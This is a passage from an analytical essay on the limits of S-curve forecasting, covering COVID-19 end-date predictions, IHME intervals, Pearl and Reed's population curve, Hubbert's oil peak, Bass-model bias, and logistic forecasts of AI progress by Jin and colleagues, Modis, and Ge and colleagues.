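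He also proposed measuring such changes by the standard deviation of a country's last five daily estimates of the end date, which he called "volatility", a term borrowed from finance. Brazil had a distant end date and high volatility. Singapore had a fairly near date but very high volatility, which Luo thought might reflect changes in testing in foreign workers' dormitories, where its cases were concentrated. The United States had a distant but stable date, and Switzerland had the nearest date and low volatility.

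Luo chose not to give margins of error or confidence intervals. He distinguished risk, which a forecaster can quantify, from unquantifiable uncertainty about "unknown unknowns", and argued that an error margin makes sense only when there is a fixed target. In the draft, the unknown unknowns concern the virus, human behaviour, government measures and testing. *Forecasting COVID-19 pandemic: Unknown unknowns and predictive monitoring* (Luo, 2021), a journal article, notes that some forecasts had influenced government policy.

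Refitting the curve daily is sensible, and Luo was right that a forecast depends on what people do next. But a change in the predicted end date doesn't necessarily mean that real-world conditions have changed, because the date can move for at least two other reasons. One is noise, which probably moved the date in Indonesia. The other is a curve of the wrong shape. If real epidemics decline more slowly than the fitted curve, each new day brings more cases than expected and the end date moves later, even if nobody changes their behaviour. This would explain why the dates in all five rows of the table moved in the same direction.

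Luo's examples show how hard it is to separate these causes. Luo suggested that the prime minister's announcement of a lockdown extension on 21 April, and the stricter measures around it, had brought Singapore's inflection point forward. But Singapore's daily count had already reached its 2020 peak of 1,426 cases on 20 April. Infections also take several days to cause symptoms and reach the official count, so a measure announced on 21 April could have had little effect on the data by 28 April. A simpler explanation is that the earlier fits had placed the peak too late. Luo attributed Italy's later end dates partly to slightly relaxed controls in the last week of April, but Italy's main reopening began only on 4 May, and fitting a curve with too short a tail would also have made the end dates move later.

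Low volatility is equally hard to interpret. Luo took it as a sign that conditions were not changing, whether or not the predicted date was accurate. Five successive fits share almost all their data and the same assumptions, so they can agree closely on a date that is wrong by years. A forecaster could test predictive monitoring by listing policy changes in advance and checking whether the predicted end dates then moved more than usual. Without such a test, the forecaster can explain any movement, so no outcome counts against the method.

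### Spain before and after its peak

Luo argued that the predicted end date mattered less than how it changed. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) went further in *The turning point and end of an expanding epidemic* (PNAS), arguing that nobody could have known the date. They fitted a model that included lockdowns to Spain's case counts and calculated the range of outcomes consistent with the data.

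Their model adds a group of confined people to the SIR model. Susceptible people enter confinement at a daily rate q and leave it at a rate p, either because they have essential jobs or because they break the rules. In the long run, a share p/(p + q) of them remains exposed. As long as only a small part of the population has been infected, the number of active cases eventually grows at the rate

(R0·p/(p + q) − 1)·(r + μ)

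where R0 is the reproduction number before the lockdown and r + μ is the rate at which infected people recover or die. If R0·p/(p + q) is below 1, the epidemic shrinks. If it is above 1, growth slows during the lockdown and then continues exponentially at a lower rate. Growth slows in both cases, so a bend in the curve does not show that an epidemic is about to peak.

With parameters from the middle of the researchers' estimates for Spain, active cases in the model double every 1.7 days at first and eventually every 31 days. They keep growing until the population starts to run out of susceptible people, because the lockdown leaves about 10% of susceptible people exposed and the epidemic would shrink only if that share were below 5%. A forecaster who assumed a logistic curve would wrongly conclude from the slowdown that the series had already reached about 95% of its ceiling.

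Castro and colleagues used Bayesian methods to fit the model to the logarithms of the counts from 1 to 29 March. The model followed the past data well, but its 95% interval for the future ranged from flattening to continued exponential growth. They estimated a 26% probability that the lockdown would produce a peak at all. Cases peaked around 18 April, which does not refute that estimate, especially since the lockdown changed after the forecast period began. The government closed all non-essential businesses on 30 March, one day after the last data point, and the forecast assumed the earlier, looser restrictions.

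Data from after the peak improved the forecasts less than one might expect. A fit to data up to 18 April again matched past cases, but actual cases departed from its most likely path after about two weeks. A fit to data up to 9 May put the date when active cases would fall below 1,000 in a range of about three months centred on the end of October. Luo's forecast of 26 April had put Spain's last case on 7 August. By late October, Spain was reporting around 20,000 new cases a day in a second wave, so even the three-month range was too narrow. The researchers had pointed out that the range held only if the decline continued as before.

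Poor data only partly explained the uncertainty. In the researchers' simulated epidemic, which had error-free data, the lockdown was too weak to produce a peak, but the fitted model still gave a 3% probability that it would. Adding more data did not always narrow the range of forecasts.

The ranges may be wide partly because the researchers assumed so little about p and q in advance, and data on mobile phone movements might have narrowed the ranges. Castro and colleagues replied that the best-fitting value of p in such a simplified model also reflects whatever the model leaves out, so it need not equal the value measured from phones. They accepted that probabilistic forecasts could be reliable for the near future if conditions stayed the same. Their criticism of logistic and Gompertz curves is stronger, because such curves cannot represent an epidemic that slows without stopping. A logistic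 fit to the same Spanish data might well have given a narrower range of dates, but only by excluding that outcome.

### Intervals that were too narrow

The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington published uncertainty intervals with its forecasts. Its first COVID-19 model fitted a symmetric S-curve to cumulative deaths in each American state and projected daily deaths and hospital needs four months ahead. White House officials cited it at press conferences in March 2020.

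*Learning as We Go* (Marchant, Samia and colleagues, 2020) compared the IHME model's forecasts of daily deaths with the deaths that states reported the next day. About 5% of outcomes should fall outside a 95% interval, but the actual shares were 73% on 30 March, 67% on 31 March, 76% on 1 April and 51% on 2 April. The direction of the misses varied. On 30 March, deaths were below the interval in 47% of locations and above it in 26%. On 31 March, they were below it in 16% and above it in 51%.

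Forecasts did not reliably improve as the day approached. For 1 April, the intervals forecast three days ahead contained the reported number of deaths in 43% of locations, while those forecast one day ahead did so in only 24%. This was probably partly because states often report deaths late and in batches, but the institute was forecasting those same reported counts and could have allowed for irregular reporting in its intervals.

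Later versions did better, and during April between 74% and 100% of next-day outcomes fell inside their intervals. Marchant and colleagues found no improvement in the central forecasts and attributed the gain to much wider intervals, which they considered too wide to be useful for planning. A major revision in early May narrowed the intervals, and coverage on 2 May fell to 45%. An end date several months away depends on the same fitted curve, and errors in the curve have much longer to grow than in these one-day forecasts.

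Other methods failed too. *A Case Study in Model Failure?* (2020) compares four models of daily deaths in New York State, including IHME's, between 25 March and 5 June. Only 10.2% of their forecasts were within 10% of the reported number, regardless of how far ahead they were made, and no model clearly outperformed the others. IHME's forecasts of intensive-care bed use were also highly inaccurate at first, and began to match actual use only in early May, when the wave was already receding.

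### Why the first wave slowed

*Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner, 2020) blames the failures on many causes, including poor data, wrong assumptions, estimates that were highly sensitive to small changes, and models that lacked epidemiological features. For forecasts of end dates, the most important missing feature was the reason cases were falling.

In the SIR model without a lockdown, infections begin to fall when the susceptible share of the population drops below 1/R0, because each case then infects fewer than one other person on average. With an R0 of 2.5, a reasonable early estimate for COVID-19, that requires 60% of people to have been infected. A national antibody survey in Spain found that only about 5% had been infected by May 2020, so the decline in infections there had to come mainly from lockdowns and more cautious behaviour rather than from a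 shortage of susceptible people.

Epidemiologists could conclude from this that infections could rise again as soon as people resumed their normal lives, because reduced contact had caused the decline. If immunity had caused it, the decline would have continued after a country reopened. Researchers at Imperial College London had warned of such a rebound on 16 March, a month before Luo's page opened. Both explanations can produce the same falling case counts, so a curve fitted to those counts alone cannot be used to determine which is correct.

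Epidemiologists could tell from the mechanism that the fitted ceilings were temporary, but they could not predict an end date from it either, because that depended on how long governments would keep restrictions, how well people would follow them and when a vaccine would arrive. Luo also knew that the ceilings were temporary. In his reports, he wrote that his model suited only a single wave, and he advised China, South Korea and Australia not to reopen their borders quickly even though the epidemic there had "theoretically" ended. But the equation he used to calculate the end dates assumed that no second wave would come.

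## Older S-curve forecasts whose outcome is known

Forecasters have also fitted S-curves to processes slower than epidemics, such as population growth, oil production and sales of new products. Some of these forecasts are old enough to compare with decades of later data.

### The population of the United States

Pearl and Reed (1920), in *On the Rate of Growth of the Population of the United States*, fitted a logistic curve to the thirteen American censuses from 1790 to 1910 and got a ceiling of 197.3 million people. They had better data than a forecaster whose series still looks exponential, because growth had clearly slowed, from 35% in the 1790s to 21% in the 1900s. Their curve's inflection point was in 1914, four years after the last census they used.

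Twenty years later, Pearl, Reed and Kish (1940), in *The Logistic Curve and the Census Count of 1940*, compared the forecast with three new censuses. The population had grown by only 7% in the 1930s, and the 1940 count was well below the curve. They had always said that a change in the conditions of growth would require a new curve. They did not know whether conditions had changed, but "as a token of good faith" they calculated a second curve, with a ceiling of 184.0 million and an inflection point in 1910. The table shows both curves in millions of people, with later census figures from *U.S. Population Data*.

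| Year | First curve (data to 1910) | Second curve (data to 1940) | Census |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 107.4 | used in fit | 105.7 |
| 1930 | 122.4 | used in fit | 122.8 |
| 1940 | 136.3 | used in fit | 131.4 |
| 1950 | 148.7 | 143.8 | 151.3 |
| 1970 | 167.9 | 160.4 | 203.2 |
| 2000 | 184.7 | 174.3 | 281.4 |

The second curve fitted the sixteen censuses better, with a typical error of 0.9 million people against 1.4 million for the first. But its forecast for 1950 was worse, at 5% too low instead of 2%. The weak growth of the 1930s came largely from the Depression and was little guide to the long-run ceiling, but it lowered the ceiling of the fitted curve. By 1970 the population had passed both ceilings. *Verhulst-type equation and the universal pattern for global population growth* attributes the faster growth to the fact that the United States, unlike the world, can gain people from outside.

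*U.S. Population Data* also includes a logistic curve fitted to all the censuses up to 2000, with a ceiling of 442.5 million people and an inflection point in the 1970s. The curve gives a 1790 population of 7.8 million, twice the actual count, so a single logistic curve no longer describes the whole record well.

Even so, the first curve forecast the 1930 population to within 0.3% of the census, twenty years after its last data point. Some of that precision was luck, since the forecasts for 1920 and 1940 were 1.6% and 3.7% too high. But the curve did better than a forecast of exponential growth at 21% per decade, which would have given 135 million for 1930 and 512 million for 2000. The logistic forecast for 2000 was 97 million too low, while the exponential one would have been 231 million too high. Pearl and Reed were wrong about where growth would stop, but they were right that it was slowing,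 and their curve was useful for forecasting the population a few decades ahead.

In 1910 the population was 47% of the fitted ceiling. By Debecker and Modis's rule of thumb, the ceiling should probably have been right to within about 20%, but in 2000 the population was 43% above it and still growing.

### American oil production

In March 1956, M. King Hubbert, a geologist at Shell, told a meeting of the American Petroleum Institute that US crude oil output would peak between about 1965 and 1970. He avoided the main weakness of Pearl and Reed's method by taking the ceiling from geologists' estimates of recoverable oil instead of estimating it from the curve. Hubbert explained in *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels* (1956) that annual output of a finite resource begins and ends at zero, and that the area under the curve of annual output is the total amount ever produced. He therefore drew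 a curve whose area matched the estimated total. Cumulative output then follows an S-curve, with its inflection point in the year of peak output.

Hubbert's own estimate was that the US would produce 150 billion barrels of oil in total, of which companies had already produced about 52.5 billion. That put the peak in about 1965. When he raised the total by 50 billion barrels, the equivalent of eight East Texas oil fields, the peak moved only to about 1970. US output had doubled every 8.7 years until 1930, and at that pace, raising the total by one-third delays the peak by only 3.6 years.

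US output peaked in 1970, as the larger estimate had predicted. The peak was higher than Hubbert forecast, at 3.5 billion barrels a year instead of 3 billion, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *World peak oil production still years away*. Output then declined for most of the next four decades, so anyone judging the forecast in 2005 would have called it a success.

Then companies learned to extract oil from dense rock by drilling horizontally and fracturing the rock with high-pressure fluid. In 2018 output averaged 10.96 million barrels a day and passed the 1970 record, as the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) reported in *U.S. crude oil production grew 17% in 2018* (2019). The EIA's *United States on track for record crude oil production in 2026* (2026) reports 13.7 million for 2025 and forecasts 13.8 million for 2026.

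Hubbert's ceiling covered only the oil that companies could recover with the methods of his time, about a third of what was underground. He expected those methods to improve too slowly to affect the date of the peak, and he was right about the 1970 peak. He also knew that a new technique could start a second wave of production, and his paper described this happening in Illinois. By about 1910, prospectors there had found most of the oil that surface geology could reveal. Output declined for 25 years, until exploration with seismographs began in 1937 and led to a second, much higher peak in 1940. Hubbert expected a third wave in Illinois from deeper, unexplored rocks, but he drew a single peak for the country as a whole.

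An independent estimate of the ceiling is therefore better than a fitted one, but it holds only for a given technology.

### Sales of new products

Market researchers have fitted far more S-curves than demographers or geologists. They usually use the Bass model, which Frank Bass published in 1969 to forecast first purchases of a new product. In each period, someone who has not yet bought the product buys it with probability p + qY/m, where Y is the number of people who have already bought it, m is the number who eventually will, p is the strength of influences other than earlier buyers, and q is the strength of imitation of earlier buyers.

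The ceiling is m, and if p is zero the curve is logistic with growth rate q. According to *Diffusion of New Products*, the pattern has recurred for many products and services in many countries. This gives good reason to expect sales to follow roughly this kind of S-curve, which makes them a favourable case for the method.

Van Den Bulte and Lilien (1997), in *Bias and systematic change in the parameter estimates of macro-level diffusion models*, investigated three recurring patterns in published fits. The estimated ceiling was often close to the number of buyers at the last observation. The estimate of q tended to fall as researchers added later data, and to be lower when the estimated ceiling was higher.

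They first refitted the model to data on twelve innovations as each series grew longer, using nonlinear least squares. On average, when the observed number of buyers rose by 10%, the estimated ceiling rose by about 5%, q fell by about 10% and p rose by about 15%. This alone did not show that the method was at fault, because the true ceiling of a market might have been rising during those years.

Van Den Bulte and Lilien therefore repeated the exercise on data simulated from the Bass model itself, with fixed parameters. The estimates changed by about the same amounts. In conditions typical of marketing studies, the fits could underestimate the ceiling m and the parameter p by 20% each, and overestimate q by 30%. The errors in m and q both make the end of growth appear too close. On a logistic curve, overestimating the growth rate by 30% shortens the predicted time from the inflection point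 to any later threshold by almost a quarter, before counting the effect of the low ceiling.

The researchers traced the problem to ill-conditioning, meaning that the data contain too little information for the number of parameters. Multiplying out the Bass equation shows where the information is missing. The number of new buyers per period is

(p + qY/m)(m − Y) = pm + (q − p)·Y − (q/m)·Y²

The term with Y makes sales accelerate, and the term with Y² slows them down. Before sales peak, Y and Y² rise together, so noisy data cannot separate their effects well. A fit with strong acceleration and strong slowing looks almost the same as one with less of both. The fit with stronger effects has a higher q and a lower ceiling, so the estimates of q and the ceiling move in opposite directions.

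It also helps explain why so many estimated ceilings are near the last observation. An estimated ceiling can't be lower than the number of people who have already bought the product, but it may be only slightly above it. If a few recent sales figures happen to be low, a ceiling that close can fit them, as in the earlier example with three readings. Once the number of buyers passes that ceiling, the next estimate has to be higher.

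The size of the bias depends on how noisy the data are, how many observations there are, and how far below the true ceiling the latest is. Since that distance is unknown, a forecaster cannot correct the estimate just by adding 20%. Many analysts wait until sales have peaked before they fit the model, which makes the estimates more reliable but the forecast less useful.

Van Den Bulte and Lilien added parameters to the Bass model to correct for its possible faults, but across six innovations this made the estimates change more as data arrived. The estimated ceiling can also fall with new data. Bemmaor and Lee (2002), in *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates*, simulated adoption with a more general model in which the curve of new buyers could be skewed in either direction. The estimated ceiling rose with new data, as in the earlier study, when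 the curve had a longer left tail than the Bass model allows, and fell when it had a longer right tail.

### What happens when a forecaster refits every quarter

Suppose a company fits a curve to its sales and finds that q is 0.4 per year and that half of the eventual buyers already have the product. If p is small enough to ignore, 99% of them will have it in 11.5 years. Over about the next six months, the number of buyers rises by 10%. If the estimates change by the average amounts that Van Den Bulte and Lilien found, the estimated number of eventual buyers rises by 5%, q falls to 0.36, and the 99% mark is now 12.5 years away. The forecast date for reaching 99% is therefore 18 months later than it was six months earlier, a delay of about nine months per quarter.

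These are averages from twelve products at different stages, so the example gives only a rough idea of the scale. A company could see its predicted end date move later like this even if the market's size and habits had not changed. Its analysts might conclude that demand was growing or that a new advertising campaign had worked, much as Luo looked for policy changes to explain the shifts in his predicted COVID-19 end dates.

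Real changes can produce the same pattern. Van Den Bulte and Lilien note that the estimated ceiling is also likely to rise, and q to fall, if the model leaves out population growth, economic conditions, marketing or differences between buyers. To separate these causes from the bias, a forecaster can simulate many data sets from the latest fitted curve, with realistic errors, and refit the model to each one at the same dates as for the real series. The simulations show how much the end date tends to move when the true curve stays the same. Only movement beyond that range is evidence of a change in the market.

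The bias shrinks as the data cover more of the curve, so the revisions should become smaller with time. Before sales peak, however, a forecaster who refits every quarter should expect to raise the estimated ceiling several times in a row, so those increases are not independent evidence that the market is expanding.

### Forecasts that level off every year

Some forecasters have repeatedly expected growth or decline to level off, without fitting a logistic curve. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a 2026 blog post by Scott Alexander, describes two cases. One is the International Energy Agency's projections of solar power in its annual *World Energy Outlook*. Successive editions showed new installations staying near the latest level or falling slightly, but actual installations kept growing. The other is the United Nations' fertility projections for countries with falling birth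 rates. Each new projection showed the decline slowing soon after publication, but it continued at about the same pace. Alexander thinks the decline may have stopped in South Korea in 2025, but it was still going on in Colombia and Chile.

The energy agency presents its main projections as scenarios that follow from governments' policies, not as forecasts, so part of the error may be due to stronger policies that governments adopted later. The UN was right that birth rates cannot fall forever. But as the years passed, both organisations kept moving the projected levelling-off to later dates.

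This error can last longer than the bias in the Bass model. Each new sales figure adds information about the ceiling, so the Bass estimate slowly improves. If forecasters instead assume growth will soon return to normal, a new observation changes only the point from which their projection levels off. They can repeat the mistake twenty times unless they compare their old projections with what happened.

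A run of forecasts that all miss in the same direction suggests bias, but less strongly when the forecasts are not independent. Ten independent, unbiased forecasts would all be too low only about once in a thousand times. Successive annual projections cover many of the same years, so one unexpected fall in the price of solar panels could make several of them too low at once.

### Which forecasts people remember

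The well-known cases are not a fair sample of S-curve forecasts. Alexander chose his for a "Hall Of Fame" of mistakes, which excludes forecasts that correctly predicted the saturation of an ordinary product. The same post mentions that the airspeed record did level off. It rose through several generations of engines and has stood at about 3,500 km/h for decades.

People also tend to remember the forecasts that succeeded. Hubbert's 1956 paper became famous for predicting the US oil peak of 1970, but in it he made other forecasts by the same method that proved too low. He expected US natural gas output to peak at about 14 trillion cubic feet a year around 1970, but it reached a record 39 trillion in 2025, according to the EIA. He also expected world oil output to peak around 2000. Science News' *The Oracle of Oil* reports that it had surpassed his forecast and exceeded 30 billion barrels in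 2014.

Famous population forecasts have erred in both directions. *Ecology of the Anthropocene signals hope for consciously managing the planetary ecosystem* recounts how the world's population passed one predicted ceiling after another, including Pearl's. It also describes a 1960 forecast by Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues, who fitted a curve with no ceiling, on which doublings came faster and faster, and concluded that the population would become infinite on 13 November 2026. World population growth has instead been slowing since the 1960s.

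A count of famous hits and misses therefore cannot show how often the method works. Van Den Bulte and Lilien's study of twelve innovations is better evidence, because they applied one procedure to every series and reported the average result. Their sample probably still favours products that sold well, since products that fail early rarely leave a record long enough to fit a curve to.

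## A 2025 forecast that the current AI wave fades by 2040

In February 2025, Jin and colleagues, researchers in Beijing and Xi'an, forecast that AI based on deep learning, the method behind today's language models, would fade around 2035 to 2040 without a fundamental innovation. They concluded that it was developing fastest around 2024, and that a technological singularity, in which AI surpasses people and improves at runaway speed, was unlikely in the foreseeable future. They used cumulative counts of notable AI systems from 1950 to 2023 and of AI papers on the preprint site arXiv from 2008 to 2023.

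### From three waves to an end date

AI research has had two booms that ended in slumps, and is now in a third. Jin and colleagues gave each boom its own logistic curve and added the curves together:

L(t) = Σ a_i / (1 + exp(−(t − m_i)/w_i))

For wave i, a_i is the ceiling, m_i the midpoint (the inflection point) and w_i the width, which is 1/r in the usual notation. A larger width means slower growth. Their fit to the count of systems gave these values:

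| Wave | Ceiling (systems) | Midpoint | Width (years) | Start and end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 15 | 1957.25 | 2.25 | 1950–1965 |
| Second | 63 | 1993.25 | 7.32 | 1967–2020 |
| Third | 1,665 | 2024.46 | 4.33 | 2009–2040 |

Jin and colleagues treat a wave as over two standard deviations after its midpoint, when it has reached about 97% of its ceiling. The third wave's width of 4.33 years gives a standard deviation of 7.9 years, which puts its end in 2040. Setting the threshold at 90% of the ceiling would move the end to 2034, and setting it at 99% would move it to 2044. Applying the original rule to the arXiv papers gives 2036, close to the early end of their range.

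On this curve, developers add about 96 notable systems a year at the peak and about 10 a year by 2040. The curve's dates are about a year too early because each total runs through the end of December but is dated as if it ended at the start of that year. The midpoint of 2024.46 therefore falls around June 2025.

### What the counts measure

Jin and colleagues took the count of systems from the statistics site Our World in Data, which gets it from Epoch AI. According to Our World in Data's *Annual number of AI systems by researcher affiliation* (2025), a system had to learn from data, come with experimental results, advance the state of the art and meet a further criterion, such as having more than 1,000 citations or historical importance. These criteria are hard to apply to recent work, so Epoch chose systems from 2020 onward subjectively.

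The resulting number counts notable systems and doesn't measure their capability. A system that barely beats the previous best counts the same as one that is ten times better. Capability could therefore rise at any speed while the number of notable systems per year stayed constant. METR's time horizon doubles every 207 days, which is more than tenfold growth in two years, and the count would not reflect that growth. A forecast that the count will level off thus gives little reason to think a singularity is far away.

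Recent years are also undercounted at first, because papers need time to collect citations and curators need time to notice them. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), a yearly survey from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), listed 61 notable models for 2024, using Epoch's database as it stood in March 2025. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) put the 2024 count at 98, using data from eleven months later. The count for 2023 rose from 105 to 119. Such low values at the end of a series make the fitted ceiling lower and the midpoint earlier.

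### Rival curves

The sum of three logistic curves has an R² of 0.9996, compared with 0.9847 for a single logistic curve and 0.9452 for an exponential. Jin and colleagues took this as strong evidence against exponential growth. But almost any flexible rising curve gets a high R² on a cumulative count, and their model had nine adjustable parameters, while an exponential has two or three. They also used a single exponential for the whole period since 1950. A fairer comparison would have kept the first two logistic waves and let only the third grow exponentially.

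Another rival, the log-periodic power law, did almost as well as their own model, the logistic sum. Physicists devised this formula for financial bubbles. In its usual form it has no ceiling, and growth speeds up until a critical date. It had an R² of 0.9995 and scored 168.88 on the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters, against 168.55 for the logistic sum (lower is better). Statisticians usually treat a difference below 2 as negligible, so the count up to 2023 gave almost no reason to prefer a curve that levels off to one that can keep speeding up.

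The yearly counts are less smooth than the cumulative ones but have the same problem. In Stanford HAI's 2025 edition, they rise from 32 in 2014 to 105 in 2023. Steady growth of 13% a year fits these ten numbers about as well as the yearly additions from Jin and colleagues' curve do, so these ten years alone show no clear sign of a slowdown.

### The parts do not add up to the total

Jin and colleagues also fitted separate curves to systems from universities, companies and collaborations between the two. These curves provide a test, because their forecasts should add up to the forecast for all systems.

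| | Midpoint of third wave | Width (years) | Ceiling of third wave | Ceiling, all waves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academia | 2017.6 | 5.45 | 310 | 346 |
| Industry | 2022.8 | 2.87 | 597 | 620 |
| Collaborations | 2021.7 | 3.12 | 285 | 289 |
| Sum of the three | 2022.3 | – | 1,192 | 1,255 |
| Total, fitted directly | 2024.5 | 4.33 | 1,665 | 1,743 |

All three curves reach their midpoints before the curve for the total does. Added together, they grow fastest at 2022.3, two years before the curve for the total, and reach 97% of their ceiling in 2034 instead of 2040. Their combined ceiling is almost 500 systems lower.

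Systems outside the three categories are unlikely to explain the gap, because their number would have to grow from about three to nearly 490. The three fitted curves add up to about 768 systems at the end of 2023, and the curve for the total gives about 771, which leaves about three for all other groups. Our World in Data's *Share of notable AI systems by researcher affiliation* (2024) lists two such groups, research collectives and non-profit organisations. In 2025, these two and all other remaining groups together produced two of the 95 notable models in Stanford HAI's count.

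The discrepancy comes from the fitting. Both sets of curves agree on the number of systems up to 2023, but by 2040 the separate curves give about 1,250 systems and the curve for the total gives about 1,700. The data did not determine the ceiling closely enough to choose between them. In the fit to the total, the third wave stood at 42% of its ceiling in 2023, below the halfway point that Debecker and Modis's rule of thumb requires.

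Jin and colleagues drew 95% confidence bands around their forecasts, but they used a formula made for straight lines. For a line through n points, the standard error of the fitted value at date x is

s·√(1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(x_i − x̄)²)

where s is the typical size of the errors and x̄ the average date. This formula covers uncertainty about the height and slope of a line. It has no term for a ceiling or a midpoint, which are the main unknowns here. In the paper's version, the sum at the bottom also lacks the "− x̄". With calendar years near 2000 as dates, that makes the second term almost vanish, so the band hardly widens as the forecast extends into the future. Even the correct formula, with the error variance that Jin and colleagues report, gives a band of less than three systems either way in 2040. Their own two forecasts for that year are about 450 systems apart.

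Refitting the curve to many simulated data sets could have given a more realistic band. A simpler test would have been to fit the model to the data up to 2018 and compare its forecast with data from the next five years.

### What later counts show

Two more years of data allow a first check. The table compares the number of new systems the fitted curves give for 2025 with the number in Stanford HAI's 2026 edition.

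| | Fitted curve, 2025 | Counted for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Academia | 10 | 1 |
| Industry | 47 | 87 |
| Collaborations | 19 | 5 |
| Total, fitted directly | 96 | 95 |

The forecast for the total was almost exactly right. It was also close for 2024, at 95 systems compared with the 98 counted. Growth of 13% a year, from the earlier trend, would have given about 113 systems in 2024 and 128 in 2025, so the logistic sum has been more accurate so far.

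This success is provisional because the counts may still change. If the 2025 count grew by as much as the 2024 count did in its first year, it would reach about 150. The earlier peak in 2023 is also inconclusive, since yearly counts are almost flat near an inflection point and random variation can easily shift the highest count by a year or two.

The forecasts by sector failed. Industry's fitted curve peaks at 52 systems a year around 2023, but companies released 87 in 2025, and at that pace they would pass the fitted ceiling of 620 in about 2027. Some of the shift towards industry may come from how Epoch selects systems. Our World in Data's *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems, by year of publication* (2026) gives newer criteria under which a model can also qualify by having over a million monthly users or costing over a million dollars to train, and companies meet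 these far more often than universities. Academic papers also take longer to gain recognition. Even allowing for both effects, the claim that industry had already passed its fastest growth is wrong, because the early, incomplete count for 2024 already included 55 systems from companies.

### The arXiv papers

Jin and colleagues fitted a new curve to a second series, arXiv papers, and called this a cross-validation, although the term usually means testing a model on data withheld from the fit. The new curve has a ceiling of about 389,000 papers, a width of 3.09 years and a midpoint of 2024.88, close to the midpoint for AI systems.

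The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both series end in 2023 and Sandberg and colleagues' simulations showed that logistic fits to unfinished growth tend to place the inflection point near the date of the forecast. Two growing series with data ending in the same year can therefore give similar midpoints even if neither is about to slow down. Jin and colleagues also fitted logistic curves to the number of internet users and the number of transistors in new graphics chips, and found that both would approach saturation after 2035. A logistic curve always has a ceiling, so these fits could not have shown growth without one. For internet users, at least, the world's population sets a limit independent of the fit.

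The peak speed of a logistic curve is K/(4w), here about 31,500 papers a year. A later count could directly refute this if it used the same definition of an AI paper, but the available counts use different ones. Stanford HAI found 62,520 AI publications in preprint repositories for 2024, about twice the fitted peak, but it used an automatic classifier on a different database, so the gap may reflect the definition alone. Its total for all AI publications grew by 6.3% in 2024, while its previous edition reported 19.7% growth for 2023. This slowdown is in the direction Jin and colleagues expected, though delays in collecting publication records may have lowered the 2024 figure.

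### The condition about innovation

Jin and colleagues' 2040 date applies to deep learning, not to AI as a whole, and only if no fundamental breakthrough comes first. They expected a fourth wave to begin before the third ended, just as the third had begun before the second ended. In their fit, the second and third waves overlapped from 2009 to 2020.

This condition is reasonable, and the table in Jin and colleagues' paper shows how much the forecast depends on it. The ceilings of the first two waves add up to 79 systems, and by 2023 there were almost ten times as many. But the paper gives no test for what counts as a fundamental breakthrough. It treats large language models as an extension of deep learning, though someone else might have called them a new wave. If notable systems keep multiplying after 2040, a defender of the forecast can say that a breakthrough must have occurred. The forecast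 would be easier to refute if the paper had named the kinds of change that would start a fourth wave.

They also promised to update the parameters every year with new data, but no refit seems to have appeared. A refit would be informative, especially for industry, where the old curve is already off by nearly a factor of two.

### Modis's curve of historical milestones

*Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (Modis, 2025) applies a logistic curve to a far longer history. Modis collected 128 milestones from several lists, including one by ChatGPT that he checked and edited, and grouped them into 14 clusters. They run from the domestication of fire 700,000 years ago to the emergence of AI, which he dates to 2023.

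He defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next milestone, and assumed that all 14 are equally important. The complexity each one adds is then inversely proportional to that time. He fitted the bell-shaped growth rate of a logistic curve to these values, using each milestone's number instead of its date. The curve peaks at number 13.75, between the Internet and AI. Its value for AI is 0.035, which implies a gap of 1/0.035, or about 29 years, and puts the next milestone in 2052. A fit to the most frequently listed milestones gives 2050.

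The forecast dates the next breakthrough of AI's rank and gives no date for the end of AI progress. It also depends heavily on how Modis dates AI. In 2022 he expected the AI milestone around 2033, but he later moved it to 2023. Because he had dated the Internet to 1995, this shortened the gap between the two milestones from 38 years to 28, which raised the Internet's complexity value by more than a third. The Internet was the last data point in the fit, because AI's value depends on a milestone that has not happened yet.

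Modis acknowledges that people remember recent events better than distant ones, which could make milestones seem to crowd together towards the present. He replies that the most important events of the last few centuries are unlikely to have been forgotten, but this doesn't address the possibility that people also overrate recent events. His 2002 study had already found complexity close to its maximum, with the Internet at the top of the curve. His forecast two decades later, with one more milestone, still places the peak next to the latest milestone.

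## The claim that AI time horizons passed their inflection point in 2025

Jin et al. and Modis fitted their curves to counts and dates. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, a preprint dated 9 February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania instead fitted a curve to a measure of ability, METR's 50% time horizon. They put its inflection point at 6 June 2025, which would mean that its fastest growth was already over. METR had fitted an exponential to most of the same data and reported no slowdown.

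### METR's exponential and its alternatives

Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons, which means exponential growth, with an R² of 0.98. They extended the line to predict that within five years AI systems would be able to do many software tasks that take a person a month. They also tried fitting a straight line to the horizons in hours and a hyperbolic curve, on which the horizon becomes infinite at a finite date, but the exponential fitted substantially better than either.

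In an appendix to their paper, METR's researchers discuss other curves, including the logistic, and say that a plateau cannot be dated from data that show no levelling off. Ge and colleagues instead read the appendix as placing the inflection point far in the future and so ruling out a plateau soon. They object that METR gave no figures to support this.

The evidence needed to rebut METR depends on which reading is correct. If METR had ruled out a plateau in the near future, a single well-fitting logistic curve with an early inflection point would be a good counterexample. If METR had said only that the data showed no levelling off, Ge and colleagues needed to find levelling off in the data.

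### A logistic curve through fifteen models

Ge and colleagues used the 15 models that METR classed as state of the art at release, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. They fitted the curve's ceiling, growth rate and inflection date by minimising the average squared gap, in minutes, between the curve and METR's horizons. On their chart, the models released since September 2024 lie along the nearly straight middle part of the curve. Because they had so few models, they tested the curve only on the data they had fitted it to, and they wrote that they aimed to estimate the inflection point, not to forecast accurately.

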